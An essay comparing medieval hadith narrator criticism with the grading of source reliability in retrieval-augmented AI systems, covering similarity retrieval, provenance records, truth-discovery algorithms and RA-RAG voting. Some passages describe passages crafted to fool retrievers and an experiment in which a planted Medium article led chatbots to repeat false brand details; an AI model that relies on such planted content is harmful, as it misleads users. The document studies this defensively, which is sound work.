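# Grading the reliability of sources that AI systems retrieve and cite: what hadith narrator criticism can contribute

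## What a retrieval system and a hadith critic each have to decide

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an AI system searches for documents and gives them to a language model, which uses them to answer a question. Companies and public bodies use RAG to get answers from material the model never learned, such as a client's files or yesterday's news. The answers then depend on the sources of those documents (authors, news outlets, web domains, accounts, datasets), and some sources are careless or dishonest.

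Muslim scholars of the eighth century had a broadly similar problem. Reports of what the Prophet Muhammad had said and done reached them through several generations of narrators, and many of the reports were false. The scholars developed a discipline for grading the narrators, called narrator criticism (*al-jarh wa-l-ta'dil*, roughly "impugning and approving").

### From a question to a cited answer

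*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name RAG. The system it describes had a retriever, which searched an index, and a generator, a language model that wrote the answer from what the retriever returned. The index held Wikipedia as of December 2018, split into 21 million pieces. Because the system searched only one encyclopedia, it did not have to decide which source to rely on. The basic steps have changed little, but many systems now search the open web, where they constantly face that decision.

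Indexing happens before anyone asks anything. Developers cut the documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. When a question arrives, the system may reword it or split it into several, and then turns it into a vector as well. It compares the question's vector **q** with each passage's vector **d**, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

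sim(q, d) = (**q** · **d**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**d**‖)

A score near 1 means that the two vectors point almost the same way, and a score near 0 means that they have little in common. Many systems add a keyword search, which does better on names and code numbers. The system keeps the passages with the highest scores, often five or ten. A slower model may then rerank these passages, or reorder them after comparing each one more closely with the question. Software puts the remaining passages and the question into the prompt, and the language model writes its answer. In the pipeline that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the answer includes a citation for each claim.

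A citation of this kind doesn't prove that the cited passage produced the answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a review of the field (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), points out that the model may have already known the answer and attached a suitable passage to it. To find out, one has to remove the passage, or replace it with one that contradicts it, and see whether the answer changes.

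The same review is a good guide to what builders of these systems work on. It divides the pipeline into five components, from indexing to the control of the whole sequence, and separately covers "agentic" systems, in which the model itself chooses whether to search, where to look and when to stop. None of the five components includes a step for grading sources. The closest method, Corrective RAG, checks whether the retrieved evidence is good enough and searches the web if it is not, but it assesses only the evidence for one question and keeps no record of how a source has performed. Tang and colleagues close with four open problems, which are the cost of each query, the agent's lack of control over the index, credit for useful searches, and unsuitable benchmarks. They do not list the reliability of sources.

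### Relevance and reliability

Suppose a patient asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner, and the index holds two relevant passages. One comes from a clinical guideline and warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding. The other comes from a post that a language model wrote for an online shop, and it says the combination is harmless. Both passages name the two drugs, discuss bleeding, and answer the patient's question. Suppose the guideline scores 0.82 and the post 0.84, which are invented but ordinary figures. The post ranks first even though the system has calculated both scores correctly, because the formula uses only the text of the question and the text of the passage. The author's identity affects the score only if it appears in the text, and then only as more words to match.

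*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) uses a similar contrast, between a peer-reviewed guideline and an AI-generated post on the same topic, to explain why a retriever that relies on similarity alone has no signal for credibility.

*Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) tested whether retrievers score true statements higher than false ones. It used short factual statements with four possible endings, one true and three altered in some detail. In one item, the true ending refers to a "Telegraph Bill" and a false one to a "Wireless Bill". Retrievers typically scored the true ending highest in 25 to 35% of cases, where guessing would get 25%. The original language models, before developers turned them into retrievers, managed 60 to 70%, so training for similarity had removed most of that knowledge. When another model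 reworded the true endings to look less like the question, a retriever and a reranker still got only about 30% of the items they had previously got right.

In the same experiment, Wu and colleagues gave the strongest retriever a thousand endings to choose from instead of four, nearly all of them taken from other questions, and its accuracy fell from 33% to 27%. They take this as a sign of weakness. It also shows that the retriever still made about four-fifths of its correct choices with 996 added endings on other subjects. The retriever was good at finding the topic, which is roughly what its developers had trained it to do, but poor at telling which sentence about the topic was true.

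Similarity is unreliable even as a measure of relevance. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of passages to see what raises a score. When the question was who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, a passage that repeated the game's title three times and never mentioned a publisher scored higher than one that named Ubisoft in the middle of sentences about a Nigerian town. When several such distractions were combined, even the best retrievers scored the passage with the answer higher less than 10% of the time. Language models given the higher-scoring passages did 34% worse than with no passages. These passages were made to fool a retriever, and ordinary documents will seldom be so lopsided, but anyone who wants to plant a false document can write one that way.

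*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, studied shortly before its relaunch for a referendum. The model ran its own web searches, with instructions to prefer reputable sources. Five reviewers, all social science students with a background in European affairs, checked the sources it cited and objected to at least one in 65 of 187 answers (35%). Of their 110 objections, 87 were that the source was untrustworthy and 23 that it was irrelevant.

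Bad sources did not make the answers visibly bad either. Answers with a flagged source stayed on the subject about as often as the others, and any difference in how well they read was too small for the study to confirm. The reviewers were less willing to call them publishable (47% against 81%), but they had the sources open, and most readers of a chatbot's answer will not.

### How the critics proceeded

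A hadith is a report of what the Prophet Muhammad said, did or approved. Much of Islamic law rests on these reports, so a false one could change what people believed God required of them. A hadith has two parts: the isnad, the named chain of people who passed it on, and the matn, its content. Jonathan Brown, a historian of Islam, gives an example in his account of hadith criticism for the Yaqeen Institute, an Islamic research organisation. The isnad is that Nasih al-Ajami reported from Simak ibn Harb, who reported from Jabir ibn Samura, who reported from the Prophet. The matn is that a man does better to teach his child good manners than to give a bushel to charity.

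According to Brown, the critics rejected this hadith because neither Nasih nor Simak was a consistently reliable transmitter and no other chain carried the report. These grounds don't concern the advice, which is harmless and even rather good. A similarity search for guidance on bringing up children would probably rank the passage near the top, and a reader could study the wording closely without discovering the problem.

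The scholar Ibn Sirin (d. 729) recalled that in the early days nobody asked for an isnad, and that people began to say "name for us your sources" when civil strife broke out. He most likely meant the war of 680 to 692. Rival parties then had good reason to attribute their own opinions to the Prophet, and Brown adds less political motives, such as new converts' attachment to Christian or Zoroastrian lore. Critics went on repeating the argument of Ibn al-Mubarak (d. 797) that without the isnad, "whoever wanted could say whatever they wanted".

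By the middle of the eighth century the critics had a settled procedure, which Brown describes in three steps.

1. They demanded a source, and set aside a report that came without an isnad.
2. Because a forger could make up an isnad, they rated every transmitter in it for accuracy and honesty, and checked that each had received the report directly from the person named before him.
3. Because a forger could also attach a respectable isnad to a new saying, they looked for corroboration from other transmitters.

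Critics worked backward in time. They first treated a hadith as a claim by the person who had told it to them, and attributed it to the Prophet only after verifying every link in between. The *musnad*, a type of hadith collection arranged by transmitter rather than subject, suited this method because a critic could survey what one person had passed on and compare it with what others had. A RAG index groups passages by subject, whoever wrote them, which is convenient for answering questions but of little help in judging an author.

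### Weight, rank and disclosure

"Which sources should the system trust?" runs together three decisions that a designer can get right or wrong separately.

Weight is how much a source's word counts when sources disagree. In the warfarin case, it determines whether the answer follows the guideline or the post. Language models give weight to sources even when no designer has told them to. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models on contradictory facts about invented people, buildings and products, each attributed to an invented source. The models generally favored government bodies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. These were openly available models of a generation or two ago, answering multiple-choice questions, so the exact order may not hold for current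 systems. Still, a RAG system built without source weighting may not treat all sources alike.

Rank is the order in which passages are passed to the model, and it also determines which ones are passed on at all. If the model reads five passages and the guideline ranks sixth, the weight the model would have given it makes no difference. Unlike weight, rank also has to account for relevance. A system that sorted by reliability alone would keep returning an excellent guideline about some other drug, which is of no use to this patient.

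Disclosure is what the system tells the reader about its sources, which means their names and perhaps a grade or the fact that they disagreed. A system can follow the guideline without telling the patient that a contrary page exists or why it passed that page over. It can also base an answer on a weak source because it found nothing better, which is defensible if it says so and much less so if it cites the source like any other.

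The hadith critics made at least two of these decisions, weighting and disclosure. Their grade for a transmitter determined whether that person's reports could be used as proof, only as supporting evidence, or not at all. The format provided disclosure, since the isnad (the chain of transmitters) came before the matn (the text of the report), and a trained reader could check the names and reach a different verdict. Ranking has no such clear counterpart, because a critic judged a report already put before him, while a retrieval system may have to pick five documents out of several million in under a second.

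Each part of the critics' procedure may add something to the methods that builders of AI systems already have, duplicate them, or fail to carry over. Rating a transmitter by comparing his reports with other people's looks much like truth discovery, a family of algorithms that use agreement among sources to estimate which claims are true and which sources are accurate. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) traces the use of truth discovery on conflicting web data to 2008. Inquiries into a transmitter's piety probably don't carry over, because a web domain or a piece of software has no obvious equivalent. The most likely addition is the critics' practice of grading every link between the origin of a claim and the person who finally hears it. Raja bases the ISNAD framework, a software design for chains of AI programs, on this practice.

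## Identifying the source and recording the path

Hadith critics had to establish who a transmitter was before they could judge how reliable he was. A critic who read "someone told me" in an isnad could not grade that person. "A group of people in Medina" and "Ahmad", a name many men shared, were little more help. A retrieval system likewise has to identify a document's source before grading it.

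### Unknown transmitters

Critics called a transmitter they could not identify *majhul*, "unknown". By the mid-800s, according to Jonathan Brown's account for the Yaqeen Institute, they had agreed that a person could be rated only if two well-known transmitters had narrated from him. Their narrations identified him and showed that he had existed. Otherwise, critics dismissed him as unknown and treated his report as unreliable.

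The critic al-Dhuhli (d. 871) gave an early statement of the rule that two transmitters are enough to establish who a man is. Al-Khatib al-Baghdadi (d. 1071) added that they don't establish that he was upright. *Teorik ve Pratik Yönleriyle Mechûl Râvi* (Kağıt, 2022), a study of unknown transmitters, quotes al-Dhuhli by way of al-Khatib.

The critics did not count transmitters strictly, either. Ahmad ibn Hanbal accepted the hadith of Khalid ibn Sumayr, although he knew of only one person who had narrated from him. He called another man unknown, although more than two people had narrated from that man. Ali ibn al-Madini sometimes gave opposite verdicts on men who had two transmitters each. Kağıt concludes that the critics cared about whether scholars knew the man, and that the number of transmitters was a rough test of this.

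Ibn Hajar (d. 1449) later distinguished two kinds of narrator who had both been called "unknown". A man was unknown in person if only one transmitter had narrated from him. He was unknown in condition if two or more had, but no critic had vouched for him. Ibn Hajar would accept a report from a man unknown in person if a qualified critic vouched for him. He suspended judgment on a man unknown in condition until more came to light. The jurist al-Juwayni (d. 1085) had already explained that if judgment on such a man is suspended and he reports that something people consider lawful is forbidden, they should abstain from it until the inquiry into him is finished.

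This is useful for a retrieval system, which will constantly find pages from authors and sites that nobody has assessed. If the system scores them all 0.5, it can't distinguish a source that is wrong half the time from one that has no record. Al-Juwayni's rule also suggests that an unknown source can justify caution before it can justify belief. For example, an unknown page's warning against taking ibuprofen with warfarin gives a patient reason to ask a pharmacist first, but its assurance that the combination is harmless would give the patient no reason to take it.

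The more common bad sources are, the more suspicious we should be of an unknown one. Hanafi jurists presumed that Muslims of the first three generations were upright, so they could act on a report from an unknown transmitter of that period if it agreed with analogical reasoning or early jurists had accepted it. For later periods they wanted proof of uprightness, because they thought wrongdoing had become widespread. By the same reasoning, an unknown website deserves less trust now that a language model can fill one with plausible articles in an afternoon.

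In Ibn Hajar's dictionary of the people who transmitted the main Sunni hadith collections, Kağıt counted 918 unknown transmitters among 8,826 entries, about one in ten. Only eight of them appear in al-Bukhari's collection and four in Muslim's, the two that Sunnis trust most, and they appear mainly in supporting or incidental places. The label also depended on the critic. Ibn Hajar listed one man as unknown despite having recorded elsewhere that an earlier critic approved of him.

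The two-transmitter rule has a fairly natural web version, in which a system grades an author only after two established outlets have published or cited them. The outlets need to be established because a spammer can set up ten sites that all link to an eleventh, and a system that only counted links would rate the eleventh as well known.

### Which unit to grade

A hadith transmitter was one person, but several things could count as the transmitter of a web page. For the page about ibuprofen and warfarin, the system could grade the author, the outlet that published the page, the web domain, the platform that hosts it, or the dataset through which it reached the index.

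The author is the closest match to a transmitter, and grading each author separates careful writers from careless ones at the same publication. But many pages carry no name, some names are false, and most authors have written too little for anyone to measure their accuracy. An outlet has a longer record and often an editor who is responsible for what it publishes, though its grade will also cover guest columns and sponsored articles. Domains are the easiest to use because every web address contains one, but a domain can be sold, and the buyer then inherits the old owner's grade. A grade for a dataset mostly measures how carefully somebody compiled it, and the entries may come from thousands of people.

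Platforms cause the most trouble because they put unrelated authors under one domain without an editor. Suppose a pharmacist and a supplement seller both write about medicines on an invented platform. The pharmacist has posted 100 articles, 95 of them accurate, and the seller has posted 900, 360 of them accurate. The platform's accuracy is (95 + 360) / 1,000, or about 46%. A system that grades by platform will pass over the pharmacist because the seller posts more. If the pharmacist had written 900 articles and the seller 100, at the same rates of accuracy, the platform would score about 90%, and the system would give the seller's claims that high grade although most of them are false.

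*I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes an experiment by Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools. Ahrefs published an article on Medium, where anyone can post, that presented false details about a brand as the findings of an investigation. Gemini, Grok, Google's AI Mode, Perplexity and Copilot all relied on this single article over the brand's own FAQ and repeated its false founder and location. The experiment does not show whether Medium's name helped or whether the investigative style was enough. Either way, a grade for Medium as a whole would not have caught the problem, since the same grade would apply to every honest writer there.

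Brown cites the tenth-century scholar al-Isma'ili, who noted that hadith critics often rated a transmitter in relation to particular teachers, so the same man could get a good grade in one place and a poor one in another. An AI system could likewise grade an author separately for medicine and for politics. Raja's ISNAD framework also makes fine divisions, counting a language model as a different transmitter whenever its version or prompt changes. Finer divisions leave less evidence for each grade, so a sensible system would probably start a new author at the outlet's grade and gradually replace it with one based on the author's own record.

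Whatever the unit, the system has to name the source correctly, and language models have been bad at working out the name afterwards. Fortune (2025) reported on a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, original publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly overall, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Newer models may well do better, but a system that records the publisher when it fetches a page doesn't need a model to guess it later.

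### What provenance records prove

Software engineers have standard formats for recording this information. The most general is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, published in 2013. PROV describes the history of a piece of data in terms of *entities* (documents or other items), *activities* (what happened to them) and *agents* (the people, organizations or programs responsible).

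Suppose a hospital's software extracts the bleeding warning from a guideline. In PROV, the guideline and the extracted passage are entities. The extraction is an activity that *used* the guideline and *generated* the passage. The software is an agent that *acted on behalf of* the hospital. Anyone who later doubts the passage can follow these links back to the guideline and compare the wording.

Like an isnad, a PROV record is only a statement by whoever wrote it. The format has no built-in way to stop a careless developer from leaving out a step, or a dishonest one from making up the whole history.

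PROV-AGENT, a 2025 extension of PROV for AI workflows, records prompts, model calls, responses and tool use in the same graph as the data. If an AI program gives a wrong dose in its final summary, an engineer can trace the graph back to the step where the number changed. The record shows which inputs the model received and what it produced, if the logging software worked and nobody edited the log. It cannot show that the model relied on a particular input, for the same reason that a citation cannot. Raja also objects that provenance systems of this type record what each program did without grading the program.

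Neither format protects against tampering by itself. A publisher can add that protection with content credentials, a signed record defined by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The basic procedure has four steps.

1. The publisher's software calculates a hash of the content, h = H(m). A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the content m.
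2. It puts h into a claim c, together with statements about the content, such as which camera or program made it and what edits followed.
3. It signs the claim with the publisher's private key, s = Sign(k, c), and attaches a certificate in which a third party states whose key it is.
4. A reader's software checks s against the certificate, calculates the hash of the content it received, and compares the result with h.

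If both checks succeed, the holder of that key signed that claim, and the content has not changed since. This is good evidence of the content's origin and integrity, but no evidence that it is true. The online shop could sign its post saying that ibuprofen and warfarin are a harmless combination, and the signature would be valid. It would prove that the shop published those words, which helps a system that already has a low grade for the shop but is of little help to one that has no record of it. The signer also supplies the statements about how the content was made, so a valid signature doesn't show that those are true either.

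C2PA began with photographs, video and audio, and has been harder to apply to text. A PDF can carry credentials inside the file. The specification now also provides a way to encode them in plain text as invisible Unicode characters. These can survive copying and pasting, but many programs strip unusual characters when they clean up text.

Retrieval systems cut documents into passages, but the publisher's hash covers the whole document as signed, so it will not match a single passage. The system has to check the signature before splitting the document and store the result with each passage. Unsigned text should get no penalty for now, since most honest publishers don't sign their articles.

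### Borrowed identities

An impostor uses the name of a source that already has a good grade. Hadith forgers did this when they attached a respectable isnad to a made-up report, and grading the names in it more carefully would not have exposed the forgery.

The critics checked with other people who knew the supposed source, because a forger could control his own chain but not what they remembered. Brown gives the example of al-Zuhri (d. 742), a prolific scholar with many respected students. If a little-known transmitter claimed to have a hadith from al-Zuhri and none of those students recognized it, the critics declared it unacceptable.

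AI systems now regularly encounter impostor sources, and some of the clearest evidence comes from shopping. In September 2026 the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, such as where to buy the brand's products and what its regional websites were. *The Verge* reported the results in November. According to Landymore's (2026) summary of that report, *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment, and 9% warned against it.

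Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports that Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds. About 9% contained a risky site, and roughly one in twenty recommended one. The rate was highest, at 16%, for questions about international shipping and local versions of a shop. Sometimes the chatbot made up a regional shop for a brand that had none. Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official store of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Risky sites appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for smaller ones. This fits the critics' experience with al-Zuhri, since a famous source leaves more material to check an impostor against.

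Podqi has a commercial interest in these findings, since it can expect more customers if brands worry more about impostors. Axios (2025) describes it as a platform for protecting intellectual property, and according to a company announcement on Venture Capital Access Online, it handles everything from detecting infringing sites to taking them down. Its definition of "risky" was also broad, covering suspected counterfeit sellers as well as abandoned domains, which a fraudster might take over later but which may harm nobody today. The questions were prepared in advance, so the results don't show how often real shoppers see such sites or lose money. The rate also fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds, within a month, so any one figure is a poor guide to what the chatbots do now.

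Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026), a narrower test, found a lower rate. It asked four chatbots for the login pages of large banks and retailers, and 1.7% of the 2,905 answers contained malicious links. Netcraft also sells protection against malicious sites, but it counted only links to live sites that attackers controlled, and it asked about large brands. Both choices would lower the figure compared with Podqi's. One AI search tool recommended a fake shop when asked for the official website of the retailer Kohl's, and the first link in an answer from Copilot led to a copy of the Wells Fargo login page.

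In Netcraft's 2025 research, the main problem was that chatbots made up web addresses, many of which nobody owned yet. The 2026 links came mostly from live search results, which means the system had accepted a real site that posed as the brand.

Signatures give limited protection here. A fake shop can get a valid security certificate for its own address, and the browser will show a secure connection, because the certificate proves only that the shop controls that address. To check whether a site belongs to Stüssy, a system has to use a source that the site's owner doesn't control, such as the list of stores on Stüssy's established website. The critics checked al-Zuhri's students in roughly the same way.

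The check fails when nobody is left to ask. Android Authority reports that fraudsters copied the website of Russell & Bromley, a British shoe retailer, after the company had stopped trading independently. It also reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found cloned stores of this kind in ChatGPT's shopping results. A system that compared the copy with its records of the old shop would have found a close match.

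## Grading accuracy from a track record

After identifying a transmitter, a critic wanted to know how accurately the man passed on what he had heard. The critic usually had no original to check against, because the teacher had taught orally and had often been dead for years. But he could compare the transmitter's version with those of the teacher's other students.

### Comparing students of the same teacher

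Critics called this comparison *i'tibar*, "consideration". According to Brown, the critic collected everything a transmitter had narrated and asked of each report whether the teacher's other students had narrated it too. If they backed him up on a very high share of his reports, for all his teachers, he was reliable. The critics described this share in words such as "mostly" and "rarely", but it amounts to a fraction:

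accuracy ≈ (reports that fellow students also narrated) / (all reports he narrated)

Suppose a man narrates 95 hadiths from one teacher and 40 from another, and fellow students confirm 90 of the first group and 12 of the second. His overall rate is 102 out of 135, or 76%, which doesn't reflect his accuracy with either teacher. His rate is 95% for the first and 30% for the second. This is a good reason to rate a narrator in relation to particular teachers, as the critics habitually did.

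A low rate of corroboration could also have an innocent explanation. Someone asked Abu Hatim al-Razi (d. 890) to criticize the secretary of the Egyptian scholar Layth ibn Sa'd for narrating hadiths from Layth that nobody else narrated. Abu Hatim replied sarcastically that the secretary had travelled with Layth and spent much time alone with him, so he had heard more. A system that compares a local newspaper with national ones should make a similar allowance, since most of what the paper prints about the town council will appear nowhere else.

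Shu'ba ibn al-Hajjaj (d. 776), one of the first systematic critics, listed the people whose hadiths he would discard:

- someone who narrates a great deal from well-known transmitters that those transmitters do not recognize;
- someone who makes many mistakes;
- someone whom others accuse of forgery;
- someone who narrates a hadith that everyone agrees is an error, and will not take it back.

The last item would be easy to apply to websites. Every news outlet makes mistakes, and whether it corrects them is public.

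Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj (d. 875) compared a man's narrations with those of people known for good memory and upright character. He rejected the man if most of his narrations disagreed with theirs, or if they hardly ever agreed. Muslim therefore gave some people's agreement more weight than others', as do most of the algorithms described below.

According to Zaman's *The Science of al-Jarh wa al-Ta‘dīl*, the earliest surviving classification of transmitters is that of Ibn Mahdi (d. 814). He divided them into expert memorizers, people who erred but were mostly right, and people who were mostly wrong. He discarded only the last group, remarking that if critics also dropped everyone who sometimes erred, nobody's hadiths would be left.

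I'tibar could also show where in a chain an odd report had started. Ibn Hibban (d. 965) took the case of a report that Hammad ibn Salama narrated from Ayyub, from Ibn Sirin, from Abu Hurayra, from the Prophet, and that no other student of Ayyub had. He told the critic not to blame Hammad yet, and to ask these questions in order:

1. Did Hammad's students in general narrate it from him, or only one of them? If they all did, Hammad really taught it.
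2. Did any reliable transmitter besides Ayyub narrate it from Ibn Sirin?
3. Did any besides Ibn Sirin narrate it from Abu Hurayra?
4. Did anyone besides Abu Hurayra narrate it from the Prophet?

A yes to any of the last three questions meant the report had some basis. If every answer was no, and the report also contradicted what these men's other students had transmitted, Ibn Hibban concluded that the lone narrator had forged it. An engineer could trace a strange number in an AI-written summary in much the same way, by checking whether other summaries of the same article include it, then whether other articles about the same study do, and finally whether the study itself does.

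Agreement among fellow students is evidence of what their teacher said, which is not necessarily what happened. If Ayyub misremembered a hadith, his best students would all repeat the mistake and keep their good grades. The critics accepted this because they graded Ayyub separately, against the other students of Ibn Sirin. A system that gives each website one score for factual accuracy does not distinguish a site that copies carelessly from one that copies faithfully from a bad source, though the two problems need different remedies.

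Since the evidence was the reports themselves, a critic could grade narrators who had died long before he was born. Ibn Adi (d. 976) often overturned an earlier critic's disapproval after going through the narrator's hadiths and finding corroboration for all of them.

### Ibn Abi Hatim's eight levels

The early critics had no common vocabulary. Zaman warns that when Yahya ibn Ma'in said there was "no problem" with a man, he did not necessarily mean what Ahmad ibn Hanbal would have meant by the same phrase. Ibn Abi Hatim al-Razi (d. 938), Abu Hatim's son, sorted the common expressions into eight levels and stated what a scholar could do with reports from people at each level.

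| Level | Description of the transmitter | Use of his reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable, precise (*thiqa*, *mutqin*) | Proof in legal argument |
| 2 | Truthful, no problem with him (*saduq*, *la ba's bihi*) | Record and examine; proof if others corroborate them |
| 3 | Venerable (*shaykh*) | Record and examine, with less standing than level 2 |
| 4 | Suitable (*salih al-hadith*) | Record as possible corroboration |
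| 5 | Lenient (*layyin al-hadith*) | Record as possible corroboration |
| 6 | Not strong (*laysa bi-qawi*) | As level 5, with less standing |
| 7 | Weak (*da'if*) | Corroboration only, with less standing again |
| 8 | Abandoned, liar (*matruk*, *kadhdhab*) | None |

Brown allows reports at level 2 to be used as proof, while Zaman writes only that scholars record and examine them. Critics distinguished between the top two levels well before Ibn Abi Hatim. When asked whether Abu Khalda was "reliable", Ibn Mahdi answered that the man was truthful and trustworthy, but that Sufyan and Shu'ba were reliable.

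Each grade on Ibn Abi Hatim's scale specifies how scholars may use a transmitter's reports, while most AI systems that grade sources use a number between 0 and 1. The difference matters when only a weak source has an answer. A source with a score of 0.3 gets little weight, but the system still accepts its answer if no other source contradicts it. A level 7 transmitter's report could not establish a claim on its own, although it might still support someone else's report. A designer could easily add such a rule to a numerical score by setting a minimum grade for any source that is the only support for a claim.

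### When a source changes

A reliable transmitter could become unreliable. Critics used the word *ikhtilat*, "confusion", for a man who lost his memory late in life and went on narrating. Motala's *Definition and Ruling of the Hadith of a Mukhtalit* adds the case of a man who had always read from his books, then lost them or lost his sight, and made mistakes when he had to rely on memory. The rule was to accept what such a man had narrated before the change, reject what he narrated after it, and withhold judgment if nobody could tell when he had narrated it.

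Reports were not dated, so critics used the student to work out when a transmitter had narrated them. If the student had studied with him only before his decline, the material was sound. Ibn al-Kayyal (d. 1523) compiled a book of transmitters who had declined and tried to record which students had heard each one before the decline and which after it. Some students had heard a transmitter in both periods. Abu Awana, for example, studied with Ata ibn al-Sa'ib both when Ata was sound and when he was confused. Ibn Ma'in, as quoted by the fatwa writer Amunpuri, ruled that Abu Awana's narrations from Ata could not serve as proof.

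The rule depends on somebody noticing the change. Turhan (2019), in *İhtilât Bilgisinin Tespitinin Güvenilirliği*, checked who noticed it for the 70 transmitters in Ibn al-Kayyal's book. For 37 of them, the man's own students did, and in 28 of those cases the student was himself a recognized critic. Turhan points out that a later scholar can find errors by comparing a man's reports, but needs a witness who met him to attribute them to a failing mind. The witness might have seen strange behavior, or heard the same hadiths from him years apart and noticed that they no longer matched.

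A web domain that changes owners is a close parallel. Suppose a regional newspaper closes, its domain lapses, and a company buys it and publishes machine-written articles under the old name. A system that followed the critics would keep the newspaper's grade for pages from before the sale, treat later pages as the work of a new source, and withhold judgment on pages it could not date. It should date each page by when the system or a web archive first fetched it, since the new owner can print any date on an article. A dataset that mixes undated pages from both periods presents the same problem as Abu Awana.

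If the system does not know about the sale, its grade will catch up slowly. Suppose it has checked 200 of the newspaper's statements and found 190 correct, and that only 10% of the new owner's statements are correct. A plain average over the whole history would stay at or above 50% for another 225 checks. Many systems instead discount old evidence by giving the latest result a fixed share of the grade:

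new grade = 0.9 × old grade + 0.1 × latest result

where the result is 1 for a correct statement and 0 for a wrong one. This would typically bring the grade below 50% after eight checks. The price is that a good source can lose much of its grade through a short run of bad luck, because the formula has nearly forgotten its earlier record.

The system in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) updates its grades after every question. It picks sources at random, with probability proportional to their usefulness scores, then scores the documents that reach the language model and adjusts the usefulness and reliability scores of the sources they came from. One weakness is that sources with low usefulness scores are seldom picked, so the system has few chances to detect any improvement in them.

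Language models change too, sometimes under the same product name. The ISNAD framework treats each new version as a new transmitter. This is stricter than the rule for ikhtilat, and it probably has to be, because a new version may be better at some tasks and worse at others. But it also means that every release starts without a track record. A developer can quickly rebuild part of that record by asking the old and new versions the same few hundred questions, as the students who heard their teacher twice did unintentionally.

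### Truth discovery

Truth discovery algorithms also grade sources by agreement. TruthFinder, which Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu published in 2008, was an early example. It set a website's trustworthiness *t* to the average confidence in the facts the site stated, and calculated the confidence *s* in a fact from the sites that stated it:

s = 1 − (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂) … (1 − tₙ)

The program alternated between the two calculations until the numbers settled. Two sites with a trustworthiness of 0.7 would give a fact a confidence of 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.91. Ten sites with a trustworthiness of 0.3 would give it 0.97, which is far too high if nine of them had copied the tenth. Yin and colleagues added a factor to lower such scores.

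In 2015 researchers at Google applied a related method to about 119 million web pages, in a project called Knowledge-Based Trust. Their software extracted simple facts from the pages, such as a person's nationality. An extracted fact could look wrong because the page was wrong or because the software had misread the page, so the researchers estimated the two kinds of error separately.

Both projects needed facts in a uniform format, which was hard to get from ordinary prose. A language model can now read a page and answer a question from it, so the approach is practical for RAG. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such system, RA-RAG.

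### How RA-RAG grades and votes

RA-RAG keeps each source's documents apart. When a question arrives, it searches one source, has the language model answer from that source's documents alone, and then moves to the next. The model may answer "I don't know". Another program then groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "November 2018" and "11/2018" count as one. The final answer ŷ is the one with the largest total weight:

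ŷ = the answer *u* that maximizes Σ vᵢ · 1(ŷᵢ = u)

Here ŷᵢ is the answer from source *i*, vᵢ is that source's weight, and 1(ŷᵢ = u) is 1 if the source answered *u* and 0 otherwise.

The system calculates the weights beforehand from a set of checking questions, without access to the right answers. It adapts a method that Li and Yu devised in 2014 for combining the judgments of crowdsourced workers.

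1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. Hold the weighted vote on every checking question.
3. Grade each source by how often it agreed with the winners: ŵᵢ = (answers that match the winning answer) / (answers other than "I don't know").
4. Rescale the grade into a weight, vᵢ = N · ŵᵢ − 1, and go back to step 2 until the weights stop changing.

The grade in step 3 is almost the same fraction as in i'tibar. In step 4, N is the largest number of different answers the sources could give, which is normally the number of sources. A source that guessed at random among N answers would be right 1/N of the time, and the rescaling gives it a weight of zero. A source that does worse than that gets a negative weight, so its support counts slightly against an answer.

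Hwang and colleagues illustrate the vote with a question about when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* started. Of six sources, three gave no answer. Two gave November 2018, with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, and one gave November 2017, with an estimated reliability of 0.89. A simple majority vote picks the wrong year, 2018. With N = 6, the two sources for 2018 have weights of 0.56 and 0.92, a total of 1.48, and the source for 2017 has a weight of 4.34, so RA-RAG picks 2017.

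The strong source would also have won without the rescaling, by 0.89 to 0.58. But three weak sources with grades of 0.3 each would then have beaten it by 0.90 to 0.89. After rescaling, their grades would have totaled only 2.4.

Querying every source for every question takes a lot of computation, so RA-RAG starts with the most reliable source and works down the list, skipping sources that have nothing relevant, until four have returned an answer. With 1,000 sources, this cut the text processed per question by 99%, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. When the system instead used the four most reliable sources whether or not they covered the question, accuracy fell to 68.9%.

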